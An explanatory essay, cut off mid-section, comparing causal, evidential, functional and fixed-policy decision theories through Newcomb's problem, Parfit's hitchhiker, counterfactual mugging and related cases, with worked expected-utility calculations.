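# What decision theory is for: fixed-policy theories compared with functional decision theory

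## Acts, policies and the problem that divides the theories

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they should choose, when they are unsure what will come of their choices. Philosophers mostly work on how agents should choose, which is called normative decision theory. They ask which choice fits an agent's beliefs and wants, without judging whether the beliefs are sensible or the wants admirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls this a minimal account of rationality. In the orthodox version, an agent facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the greatest expected value, judged by its own beliefs and wants.

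Several rival camps accept that line and still disagree about what to choose. In one famous thought experiment, the payoffs of their choices differ by most of a million dollars. Part of the disagreement comes from the less-discussed question of what a decision theory is for. It might be a standard for judging an agent's current act, a way of picking a good plan in advance, a specification for a good decision-maker, or mostly a means of understanding what rationality is.

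### Decision problems and expected utility

A decision problem consists of a set of options, the states the world may be in, the utility of each option in each state, and the agent's probabilities. For example, a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella has two options, and the world has two relevant states, rain or no rain. The possible outcomes range from a comfortable stroll to a miserable wet one.

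Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The theory averages these numbers, so the sizes of the gaps between them matter as well as their order. Utilities are usually measured with lotteries. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, but once they are fixed, every other value follows.

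The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Say the walker puts the chance of rain at 0.3, and values a dry walk without an umbrella at 10, any walk with one at 8, and a soaking at 0. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Carrying it has an expected utility of 8, so she carries it.

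Her choice has no effect on the weather, which keeps the sum simple. A student deciding whether to study for an exam does affect the outcome. In Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the student notices that she would prefer not to have studied whether she passes (utility 5 against 1) or fails (−2 against −8). But studying changes her odds of passing, so this preference doesn't settle whether she should study. If she has a 90% chance of passing when she studies and 20% when she doesn't, studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

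The weight on each state therefore has to be its probability *if the agent performs the act*, and that "if" has two readings.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as ordinary conditional probability. Causal decision theory (CDT) reads it as a claim about what would happen. For an act A and states S, the two formulas are:

EDT: value of A = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

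CDT: value of A = Σ P(A □→ S) × U(A and S)

Here U is utility, Σ means the sum over all states, and both theories pick the act with the highest total. P(S | A) is the probability of S supposing the agent learns that she does A. It equals P(S and A) divided by P(A), so it is undefined for an act the agent is certain she won't perform. The box-arrow means "if A were performed, S would be true". Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 theory is the model for EDT, thought of the agent as ranking items of news by asking which act she would be happiest to hear she had performed. A causal decision theorist instead asks which act would do the most good.

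CDT's formula requires a reading of the conditional "if I were to do A" that holds the past fixed. As Buchak points out in *Decision Theory*, one can also read the conditional as reasoning backwards, from the act to whatever must have led up to it. David Lewis's 1981 version of CDT builds the required reading into the states. Each state K is a full hypothesis about whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now, and the value of A is Σ P(K) × U(K and A), where the probabilities are unconditional.

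The two formulas agree in the student's case, because studying is correlated with passing only because it helps her pass. They can disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Robert Nozick, the Harvard philosopher who brought the subject to general attention, retold one of his examples in a guest contribution to Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 *Scientific American* column. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a dominant gene for a disease that kills in middle life, and the same gene makes people inclined toward scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should choose baseball because choosing scholarship would be evidence that he has the gene. The choice changes the man's estimate of who his father is but has no effect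 on the fact.

### Newcomb's problem

If all cases were like that one, EDT would have few defenders. The dispute continues because of Newcomb's problem. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the following version. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice and left. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if the forecast was that the agent would take only box B. The agent knows all this.

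| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Treat dollars as units of utility. By EDT's formula, taking one box makes it 99% likely that the million is there, and taking both makes it 1% likely:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an agent who follows EDT takes one box, and it isn't close.

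By CDT's formula the act can't touch the contents of box B, so the probability that the box is full is the same number, p, in both rows:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of p. The table supports the same conclusion without probabilities, since the lower row pays more than the upper one in each column. Decision theorists say that taking both boxes *dominates* taking one.

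EDT recommends taking one box even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. Let q be her accuracy, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. EDT values one box at q × $1,000,000 and both boxes at (1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000. One box has the higher value when q is greater than 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 50.05%. Many of Gardner's readers wrote in with this figure, and Nozick noted that it depends on treating utility as proportional to money; with a different utility curve, the threshold moves. One correspondent, the political scientist William Riker, proposed that one-boxers and two-boxers have different curves. Nozick replied that two people can agree about every ordinary gamble and still disagree about the boxes. CDT recommends both boxes at every level of accuracy and for any utility curve, so long as the agent prefers more money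 to less. Some philosophers hold that a *perfect* predictor would reduce the choice to a million or a thousand, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* rejects this on the grounds that, however accurate the forecast, the agent who took one box would have done better with two.

An agent who knows that she follows CDT will put p at about 0.01. She expects to leave with $1,000 and does not hope to outwit the predictor. She takes both boxes because she thinks the million was never on offer to her. Schwarz's chapter supports her with an imaginary friend who has seen inside box B and wants her to get as much money as she can. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether box B is full or empty, and the agent knows this in advance, so she can follow the advice even though the friend does not exist. The argument for taking one box is that people who do so nearly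 always leave with a million, and getting money was the only goal in the problem.

Neither argument has won general agreement. Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American*, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. The Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

### Three questions in one word

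Some of this disagreement may come from the word "decision", which can mean an act, a policy or the design of an agent. The earlier example of the walker can show the difference between an act and a policy if we give her a weather forecast.

The forecast is an *observation*, something she learns before she acts. *Updating* means using the observation to revise her probabilities before she evaluates her options. If forecasters announce rain on 80% of the days when rain comes and on 20% of the days when it doesn't, she should raise her probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63, when they announce rain. A *policy* is a complete rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make, such as "umbrella if they announce rain, otherwise none". With two possible forecasts and two acts, there are four policies.

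In everyday problems it makes no difference whether she picks a policy at breakfast or waits for the forecast and then picks an act. The expected utility of a policy is a sum with one term for each observation:

value of policy π = Σ P(x) × [ Σ P(S | x) × U(π(x), S) ]

where x runs over the observations and π(x) is the act the policy assigns to x. What she plans to do on hearing "rain" affects the "rain" term and no other. So the best policy is just the best act after each forecast, put together in a list. But the formula takes for granted that neither the forecast nor the weather depends on which policy she has. Once a predictor examines the policy and sets the payoffs accordingly, that assumption fails, and the best policy may include acts that look bad when their moment comes.

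In Newcomb's problem the agent sees nothing informative before she chooses, so her only policies are "take one" and "take both", and act and policy differ only in timing. CDT recommends taking both boxes if she is choosing an act after the predictor has gone. But suppose she can adopt a policy beforehand, because somebody offers to bind her to one box the evening before the prediction. Her commitment would then help to cause the prediction, so CDT's own formula gives $990,000 for binding herself to one box and $11,000 for binding herself to both, the same figures as EDT's. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, a CDT agent would leap at the offer. The two recommendations are consistent because her options the evening before have different effects from her options after the prediction.

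The question of which kind of agent it is best to be, or to build, is broader than the question of which policy is best for one problem. An agent's habits and decision procedure will shape how she acts in many problems, including ones nobody has foreseen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory, a rational person would cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares note that, by CDT's own standards, an agent who can rewrite her decision procedure should stop using CDT for future problems of this sort but keep using it where the prediction has already been made. They count this against CDT as a theory of rational choice, but some causal decision theorists accept that rationality can be inconsistent over time in this way.

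A person who calls taking one box "the rational decision" could therefore be making a claim about the act, the policy or the agent, and a committed two-boxer can agree with the claims about the policy and the agent. The two sides still disagree about whether a good answer about policies or agents settles what to do when the boxes are on the table.

The physicist William Newcomb devised his puzzle in 1960, and Nozick published it in 1969 as a conflict between maximising expected utility and avoiding dominated acts. Robert Stalnaker suggested the causal formula in a letter to Lewis in 1972. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978, Brian Skyrms published his own version in 1980, and Lewis published his in 1981. All of them asked which act to choose. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) on the internet forum LessWrong. A UDT agent does what looks best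 from her standpoint before observation. Yudkowsky and Soares name Dai's work among the forerunners of functional decision theory (FDT), which they set out in 2017. An FDT agent chooses as if fixing the output of the mathematical function that her decision procedure computes. Yudkowsky and Soares's formulas compare acts, but they say in a footnote that they would prefer the agent to compare policies, a change that matters only in certain problems with several agents.

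## Judging, guiding and explaining single choices

Most academic philosophers who work on decision theory evaluate one choice at a time. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* describes the subject as a search for rational principles to evaluate the acts open to an agent "at any given moment", given what she values and how she sees the world. People evaluate acts for several purposes, and a theory that suits one purpose may suit another badly.

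Johanna Thoma, in her survey chapter *Decision Theory*, imagines deciding whether to spend a year on a boat in the Caribbean. She puts the chance that the boat is seaworthy at 50%. The year is worth 200 to her if the boat is sound and 20 if it isn't, and staying at home is worth 100 either way. Going has an expected utility of 110, compared with 100 for staying, so she should go. Here she uses the theory to make up her mind, which she calls its action-guiding use. A friend with the same figures could use them to predict that she will go, or to judge afterwards whether going was rational. The friend could also infer from her going what she must have believed and wanted. Lewis thought this kind of interpretation was central to decision theory, which he called the core of our common-sense theory of persons, "dissected out and elegantly systematized". Thoma (2021) quotes and challenges this passage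 in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*.

Thoma warns against treating guidance and judgement as the same thing. Someone can act rationally by the standard of expected utility without having calculated anything. Expected utility could be the right standard for judging decisions but a bad method for making them, if most people calculate it badly and do better with rules of thumb.

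### Bermúdez's three roles

In *Decision Theory and Rationality* (2009), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez asked whether one theory could guide action, assess it, and also explain and predict it. He concluded that no single theory could do all of this. Buchak (2009) explains in her review of the book that he treats expected utility theory as a formal core that theorists have to complete before they can use it. They must settle what utility measures, when two outcomes count as different, and how an agent's preferences at one time bear on her choices at another. The table gives his verdicts on the main proposals.

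| Way of completing the theory | Guides action? | Assesses action? | Explains and predicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference is whatever the agent's choices reveal | Partly | No | Some prediction, no explanation |
| Utility measures how good outcomes really are | No | Yes | No |
| The same facts make the same outcome, however described | Yes | Yes | Not fully |
| Outcomes can differ because the agent sees them differently | Yes | No | Yes |
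| The agent plans around her future preferences | Yes | No | No |
| The agent sticks to her earlier plan | No | Yes | Yes |

The rows about outcomes come from cases like a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens 600 people. Most subjects prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when the experimenters describe the same options by the number of deaths, most prefer the gamble to 400 certain deaths. Predicting these choices requires treating "200 saved" and "400 dead" as different outcomes, because people respond to them differently. But someone assessing the choices has good reason to treat them as the same outcome and call the switch a mistake.

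The last two rows concern choices over time. A man would like to go to a bar and not drink, but he knows that once he is there he will want to drink. If he plans around that, he stays at home. If he is resolute, he goes and refuses the drink. Bermúdez thought resolution was a good standard for an observer who regards the man as one agent throughout the evening. At the bar, though, the man can act only on his current preferences. If he now wants to keep to his plan, he is just doing what he now prefers, and if he doesn't, it is hard to see what could motivate him to refuse the drink. Anyone who tells agents to carry out earlier plans needs to answer this objection.

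Bermúdez argued that we can't use a different theory for each role, because the roles can't be separated. The axioms have authority over our beliefs and desires only because we deliberate with those beliefs and desires, so a theory that can't guide action can't assess it either. He drew a similar link between guidance and explanation. Since no theory fills all the roles and none can fill just one, he concluded that decision theory fills none of them.

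Buchak finds the case against a single all-purpose theory mostly convincing. She doubts the argument that the roles succeed or fail together, because it conflicts with the verdicts in the table. The theories that were good for assessment failed as guides because they relied on facts the agent can't use in deliberation, such as what is really good. If so, their authority in assessment must come from something other than their usefulness in deliberation. She thinks a theorist could respond by allowing that a theory may assess choices without guiding them, or by assessing agents only on what they do with the facts available to them and treating a badly framed problem as some other kind of failing. She finds the first response more compelling.

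The line between facts an agent can use and facts she can't is also less sharp than Bermúdez needs. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, point out that people can be wrong even about their own credences, utilities and available acts. So even a theory built entirely from the agent's own attitudes can prescribe an act that she doesn't recognise as the one prescribed.

Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018), in *Decision Theory Made Relevant*, find the theory largely absent from managers' decisions, with exceptions such as the research departments of financial institutions. A homeowner who faces a 1% chance of a hurricane can use the theory to decide whether to insure. She should do so if paying the premium reduces her utility by less than about 1% of what she would lose if a hurricane struck and she went uncompensated. Nobody has comparable figures for a war or a financial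 crisis. Gilboa and his co-authors suggest treating the theory as a framework for a conversation, in which the theorist sometimes supplies the answer and sometimes only challenges the manager's intuition and logic. Managers can use this more modest guidance without becoming expected utility maximisers.

### Weatherson's idealised decider

Brian Weatherson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, thinks it is a mistake to look to decision theory for guidance. In *The End of Decision Theory*, he holds that the theory describes how a certain kind of idealised decider decides, and that this description is valuable because it helps explain how real people behave.

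Economists already use the theory like this. One of Thoma's examples is adverse selection, which George Akerlof explained in 1970. Suppose sellers of used cars know which cars are faulty and buyers don't. Buyers offer what a car of average quality is worth, so owners of good cars withdraw, which lowers the average quality and then the price. Real buyers and sellers don't calculate perfectly, as those in the model do, but the model still helps to explain why good used cars are hard to find.

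On Weatherson's view, we shouldn't do what ideal deciders do, or even try to be more like them, because much of what they do makes sense only given how they differ from us. Weatherson (2024, *Ties*) illustrates this with a supermarket example. David wants a can of chickpeas. Some cans on the shelf are slightly easier to reach, and some have a tiny dent or a faded label that makes the contents very slightly more likely to be bad. The cans almost certainly differ in expected utility, so an ideal maximiser would take the best one, which she can identify without effort. David can't, and the effort of finding it would outweigh the benefit, so he should take any sound-looking can within reach. He does open the carton when he buys eggs, because cracked eggs are more common than bad cans and checking is easy.

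A natural repair is to count the effort of thinking as part of the problem, but this starts an infinite regress, because the enlarged problem also takes effort to solve, and so does the problem that includes that effort. Weatherson answers that David only needs habits that match the best solution for someone with his limits, whether or not he has ever thought about how much to calculate.

Copying an ideal decider can also go wrong because of what has to come afterwards. In a review of Paul Weirich's *Realistic Decision Theory*, Morton (2005) observes that theories of ideal rationality can require acts that we are capable of but that turn out badly unless we follow them with others that are too hard for us. A chess novice can copy a grandmaster's queen sacrifice, but he can't play the ten exact moves that would justify it, so he loses his queen for nothing.

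I don't think these cases establish everything Weatherson wants, though.

 

They show that maximising expected utility is often a bad method. A defender of the usual view can accept that and still judge David's habits by their expected utility, taking into account the time and effort spent thinking. The stronger claim, that decision theory's only purpose is explanation, needs a separate argument.

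Making explanation the aim would also change what counts as evidence. It would be no objection to CDT that its followers leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000, since a model of people who do badly may be what explains why people do badly. Intuitions about cases would also lose their usual role. Many philosophers let verdicts on cases and general principles support each other, but *How to not do decision theory backwards* (DiGiovanni, 2026) objects to giving the verdicts any direct weight. For someone with Weatherson's aim, an inclination to take one box is behaviour to explain, whether or not anything justifies it.

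A stable pattern of behaviour would count against CDT if a rival theory's idealised decider explained it better. Suppose people in one-off, anonymous games cooperated far more often when they believed that their partner reasoned exactly as they did, and went on doing so after plenty of practice. EDT and FDT would explain this simply, while a causal decision theorist would have to add an assumption, such as a special concern for similar people or a habit left over from repeated dealings. The evidence would favour FDT over EDT only if the same people also ignored correlations that don't run through shared reasoning, like the one between scholarship and the gene in Nozick's example. If they ignored both kinds of correlation, FDT would be the wrong idealisation. Most markets contain no predictors or copies of the traders, so the three ideal deciders would behave alike there, and ordinary economic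 data would do little to distinguish them.

Even a clean experiment would be open to dispute, because a theorist can save almost any hypothesis by redescribing the outcomes. A person who takes one box might be following CDT and giving up $1,000 to avoid feeling greedy. Thoma describes the general worry that if outcomes can be distinguished as finely as one likes, redescribing them can make even circular preferences disappear. So the test needs independent evidence about what people want, and a way to attribute beliefs to imperfect people. Neth (2023) says in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* that, on the standard theory, it makes no sense to ascribe credences to someone who has any irrational preferences. That presumably includes everyone whose behaviour needs explaining.

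### Criterion of rightness and decision procedure

The example of David's chickpeas shows the difference between what moral philosophers call a *criterion of rightness* and a *decision procedure*. A criterion of rightness is a standard for what makes an act right or a decision rational, while a decision procedure is a method for reaching decisions. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) explains the difference with chess. Checkmate settles who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly. She does better with rules such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, utilitarians hold that the right acts are those that maximise total wellbeing, but they can still advise people to be kind to their friends and almost never lie. Someone who had never heard of utilitarianism could in principle act rightly by its standard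 in every decision.

As a criterion, CDT is the claim that a rational decision is one whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. This doesn't imply that anyone should calculate causal expected utilities when making decisions. MacAskill says he is very glad that he doesn't use any of the theories as a decision procedure. He argues that Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly asking which procedure would serve an agent best over her lifetime, and judging acts by whether they conform to it. If he is right, FDT and CDT are often answers to different questions.

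Theories can also differ in what their criterion applies to. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that theories of practical rationality should evaluate decisions rather than ordinary physical actions. A driver who decides to brake but finds the pedal broken has decided well, even though she never brakes.

### Dispositions worth having and acts worth doing

The best argument for judging the act alone is that the act is all the agent can still change. When she stands in front of the two boxes, she can choose which to take, but she can't change what sort of person she was when the predictor examined her. It may have been excellent to be a one-boxer then, but that is a fact about her character, and she is now deciding what to do.

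In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave a case in which the two differ, adapting an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed man breaks into a house and threatens to shoot the owner's children one by one unless the owner opens his safe. Refusing is dangerous, but so is giving in, because the robber may then kill the witnesses. The owner takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. When the robber threatens the children, the owner says that he loves them and so the robber should go ahead and kill them. Threats are now useless against him, and the robber's best course is to leave before the police arrive. Parfit called this "rational irrationality", because it is rational for the owner to take the drug even though what he then says and does is irrational.

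The case is a problem for the view that acts are always rational if they flow from a rational disposition. It would be perverse to say that the owner reasons well when he invites the robber to shoot his children, even though it is lucky that he does so. A defender of one-boxing can reply that the drug destroys the owner's ability to reason, while a one-boxer can reason clearly and give an argument for her choice. This difference is real, but it means that she needs that argument and can't rely only on her disposition having been worth having.

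MacAskill extends this way of thinking into what he calls global CDT, which applies the same causal test separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else one might evaluate. In each case, the right one is whichever maximises expected utility. His example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player then gets more by defecting whatever the other does, since she gets 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. If those payoffs include everything she cares about, defecting is the right act.

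Now suppose that her partners can read her character correctly 90% of the time, and cooperate only when they think she is a cooperator. The two characters she might acquire have these values:

Cooperator: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

Defector: 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4

So she should become a cooperator, since her character will cause other people to treat her better. Each time she then cooperates, she does the wrong thing because she has the right character. MacAskill dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" for this, because the disposition is rational and the act is irrational, so no single thing is both.

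Many critics find that unsatisfying. It seems odd to insist that taking both boxes is rational and then, because CDT recommends it, pay for a treatment that prevents one from ever doing so. The critics conclude that a theory must be defective if it recommends abandoning itself.

The usual reply is that the agent abandons a procedure but keeps the standard. CDT recommends the treatment for its effects, just as it recommends accepting the offer to bind oneself the evening before the prediction. Similarly, if people distrust anyone who thinks like a utilitarian, some utilitarians would do more good by ceasing to think like one, but that doesn't show that utilitarianism is false. Any theory can also recommend its own abandonment in a hostile enough world. MacAskill imagines one where people burn followers of FDT at the stake. FDT's supporters wouldn't accept that as a refutation, so being better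 off without a theory can't be enough to refute it.

This reply clears CDT of inconsistency but leaves some discomfort. The people with the stakes punish agents for the name of their theory, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what agents would choose. The chess comparison is also imperfect, because a chess player needs rules of thumb when she can't calculate every line, but a CDT agent can calculate everything in Newcomb's problem correctly and still get only $1,000. Edward McClennen, quoted in Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), wanted an account of "rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability". A causal decision theorist can point out that being open to reason was also a liability for Parfit's homeowner until he took the drug. To infer that one-boxing is rational because the disposition to one-box is good, the critic has to explain why the same inference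 fails for the drugged man.

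## Choosing a policy in advance and keeping to it

One way to meet that demand is to say that the inference holds even for the drugged man. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, accepts that everything Parfit's homeowner does under the drug is rational, because it belongs to the plan that gives his family the best chance of surviving. The robber leaves only because he is sure that the man will let him escape. Once the robber has gone, a sober homeowner could write down his number plate and phone the police. Barnett's homeowner wouldn't, even if his family had survived without his needing the drug, because he carries out his part of the best plan even after it has stopped doing him any good.

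Several theories of rational choice work like this. "Fixed-policy" is a convenient label for the family, but there is no school of that name, and the members disagree about a good deal. What they share is a rule with two steps. Before observing anything, the agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility. Then she performs whichever act that policy assigns to what she observes. The first step uses this formula:

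value of policy π = Σ P(o if π) × U(o)

Here o ranges over the possible outcomes, and P gives the agent's probabilities before observation. The formula for the walker with the umbrella assumed that her policy had no influence on the forecast. In this formula, the agent's policy can affect what the agent observes.

The "if" in a fixed-policy theory can still be causal or evidential. Barnett argues for the causal reading with a case much like Nozick's scholar, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Someone who ranks policies by what they are evidence for will avoid smoking, even though no policy of hers could have caused the lesion.

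Most people change a plan when they learn that keeping to it will now leave them worse off. The second step of the rule forbids this. A fixed-policy agent uses her observations to look up the act her policy assigns to them, but not to rank the policies again.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The example that best supports these theories comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. A traveller's car breaks down at midnight in the desert, and only one other driver is near. She has no money on her, so she offers to pay him for a ride when they reach her home. She can't lie convincingly, and the driver will take her only if he expects her to pay.

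Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her, the fare is $1,000, and the driver reads people correctly 99% of the time. If he leaves her in the desert, she gets nothing.

| Her policy on reaching home | If the driver expects payment | If he expects refusal | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $999,000 (99% likely) | $0 (1% likely) | $989,010 |
| Refuse | $1,000,000 (1% likely) | $0 (99% likely) | $10,000 |

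Judged in advance, paying is much better than not paying. It stays better as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

Suppose he has driven her home. She has $999,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. A CDT agent refuses because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. An EDT agent also refuses, although she takes only one box in Newcomb's problem. There, taking one box is good news about the contents of a box she can't see into. Here, she already knows she has been rescued, so paying would give her no good news. The driver can predict in the desert that either agent would refuse, so 99 times in 100 he leaves her there.

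Either agent would welcome a contract that fined her $2,000 for not paying, but she can't get one in the desert. A fixed-policy agent doesn't need one, because she will pay anyway and the driver can see that she will. Barnett counts this ability to give credible assurances as a strength of the approach.

### What the agent keeps to

Fixed-policy theories differ over what the agent should hold fixed, and some require much more of the agent than others.

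In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to show that morality can be in a person's own interest. He compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for her at each moment. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people whom she expects to cooperate, and defects against the rest. If others can tell the two apart reasonably often, the constrained maximiser enters profitable partnerships that the straightforward maximiser misses. MacAskill's global CDT also endorses becoming a constrained maximiser. Gauthier went further and said that if the disposition is rational, so are the acts that express it.

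Gauthier later narrowed this view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), arguing that an agent should keep to a plan only while she expects to do better by finishing it than she would have done had she never adopted it. The hitchhiker's plan passes this test, since without it she would probably be dead. The test fails for someone who threatens to blow up herself and her rival, if the rival ignores the threat. Carrying it out would then be worse for her than never having made it, so on Gauthier's view she need not do it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, name him as a forerunner of choosing by policy, but his later test is weaker than the two-step rule because it lets an agent abandon her plan after some observations.

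In Edward McClennen's theory, the agent holds fixed a plan that she has actually made. His resolute chooser, from *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), decides on a course of action and then follows it, even when she would choose differently if she were starting afresh. Bermúdez's man who goes to the bar and refuses the drink is resolute in this sense. Resolute choice does not apply to a traveller who never thought about paying, since such a traveller has made no plan.

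In Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, an act is rational if it would come from the disposition that would have been most beneficial to have. A disposition is a standing tendency to respond to a kind of situation. The traveller can apply this theory without having made a plan, or even thought about deserts, beforehand. But she does have to decide what kind of situation she is in. "Keep your promises" and "pay drivers who can read your face" both cover her case, but if the driver is a poor judge of character, only the first calls for her to pay.

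Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010) starts from a complaint. He thinks it regrettable if a theory leads agents to act differently from how they would have bound themselves to act, had they been able to. His remedy is to have the agent choose one comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to every decision problem she could ever face. She evaluates it with her *initial credences*, the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence at all. In Barnett's notation, the value of a strategy π is

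Σ P(IC) × Σ IC(o : π) × U(o)

where the first sum runs over the initial credence functions IC that she might have had, and the second over outcomes. The colon is ambiguous on purpose. Readers can take it causally or evidentially, according to taste.

UDT came from people thinking about computer programs. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that receives an input containing all its memories and sensations and must return an output. The world is a larger program that runs this algorithm, possibly in several places. For each possible output, the algorithm works out how the larger program would run, and it returns the output with the best results on average. Because the agent is a program, its choice also settles what any logically equivalent program does, wherever it is running. Yudkowsky and Soares later called this kind of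 link subjunctive dependence.

A UDT agent holds fixed the weight she gives to each way the world might be, and never strikes out the possibilities that her observations exclude. She can still use evidence, as Dai shows with an example. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them out one at a time, and before each draw the agent gives a probability that the next ball is red. She earns more for more accurate probabilities. The policy that scores best over all possible orders of drawing starts with 1/2 and gives 4/9 after one red ball, as an agent who updates would. The two methods agree when the payoffs don't depend on what she would have done after some other observation.

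Barnett's policy-based CDT tries to get similar results using only ordinary causes. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's policy is a cause both of her act and of the prediction. A CDT agent considers changing the act, which leaves the prediction where it was. Barnett's agent considers changing the policy, and then both change. The formula is

value of act a = Σ P(o | do(policy = a)) × U(o)

where "do" means setting something by hand and following its effects forward, and "policy = a" is short for being the kind of agent who does a in this problem. For Newcomb's problem the formula gives the same figures as CDT gave for binding oneself the evening before, so the agent takes one box. Barnett in effect gives the agent, when the boxes are already in front of her, the options that CDT gave her only on the previous evening.

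### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker who pays has at least been rescued. In *counterfactual mugging*, a case that Vladimir Nesov introduced on LessWrong in March 2009, the agent who pays gets nothing in return.

A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid the $100 on tails. She knows all this and trusts him. The coin lands tails and he asks for the money.

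If the predictor is always right, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 before the toss, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands tails, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. Even if the predictor is imperfect, paying has the higher value in advance as long as he is right more than 50.5% of the time.

CDT and EDT agents both refuse when he asks, though either would have agreed to pay if he had asked before the toss. A UDT agent pays because, according to *Another attempt to explain UDT*, her decision affects both the heads world and the tails world, the two worlds have equal weight, and learning that she is in the tails world changes neither fact. Dai's post models the case as a short program, with the two sides of the coin swapped and the agent starting with $100. She then ends up with an average of $5,050 if she pays and $100 if she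 refuses, so the difference is again $4,950.

Barnett's theory could recommend either paying or refusing, because the coin lands after the agent has acquired her policy but before she acts. When she imagines having a different policy, she could still assume that the coin landed tails, or she could treat it as not yet tossed. Barnett chooses the second option and so recommends paying, but concedes that there is no compelling argument for that choice in this case. Barnett supports it with the hitchhiker case, where the agent would also have to ignore something she has learned, namely that she is safely home.

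That support looks weak, because the two cases differ on Gauthier's later test. The hitchhiker who pays is better off than she would have been without her plan, while the agent who pays the mugger is $100 worse off than without hers, given how the coin fell. Someone could therefore accept everything Barnett says about the desert and still refuse the mugger, though she would have to accept that the predictor foresees this and gives her nothing on heads. Meacham's agent and Dai's can't accept that, because they insist on doing as well as possible as judged before the toss.

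One worry is that such agents are easy to rob, since a crook could toss a coin until it came up tails and then tell the story. Barnett answers that this would be a different decision problem. If the "predictor" never pays out, a policy of giving him money has negative value from the start, and a fixed-policy agent refuses. The agent therefore needs some evidence about the people she is dealing with before she can rank her policies, and real muggers would presumably have a poor record of paying out.

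### Two copies who need to differ

UDT as Dai first described it chose an output for the input it had received, without comparing whole policies. Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best overall strategy, but then found a case in which this seemed to fail. The correction appeared in February 2010 as *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*.

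In Dai's example, someone copies the agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

If copy 1 chooses A, its payoff depends on what copy 2 would then do. If copy 1 thinks that copy 2 will always match it, both options are worth nothing. If it thinks that copy 2 will always do the opposite, both options are worth $10. Either way, the options are tied. Suppose the program breaks ties alphabetically, so that copy 1 chooses A. Copy 2 is running the same program and faces the same tie, so it also chooses A, and they both get nothing.

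Choosing a policy solves the problem. There are four:

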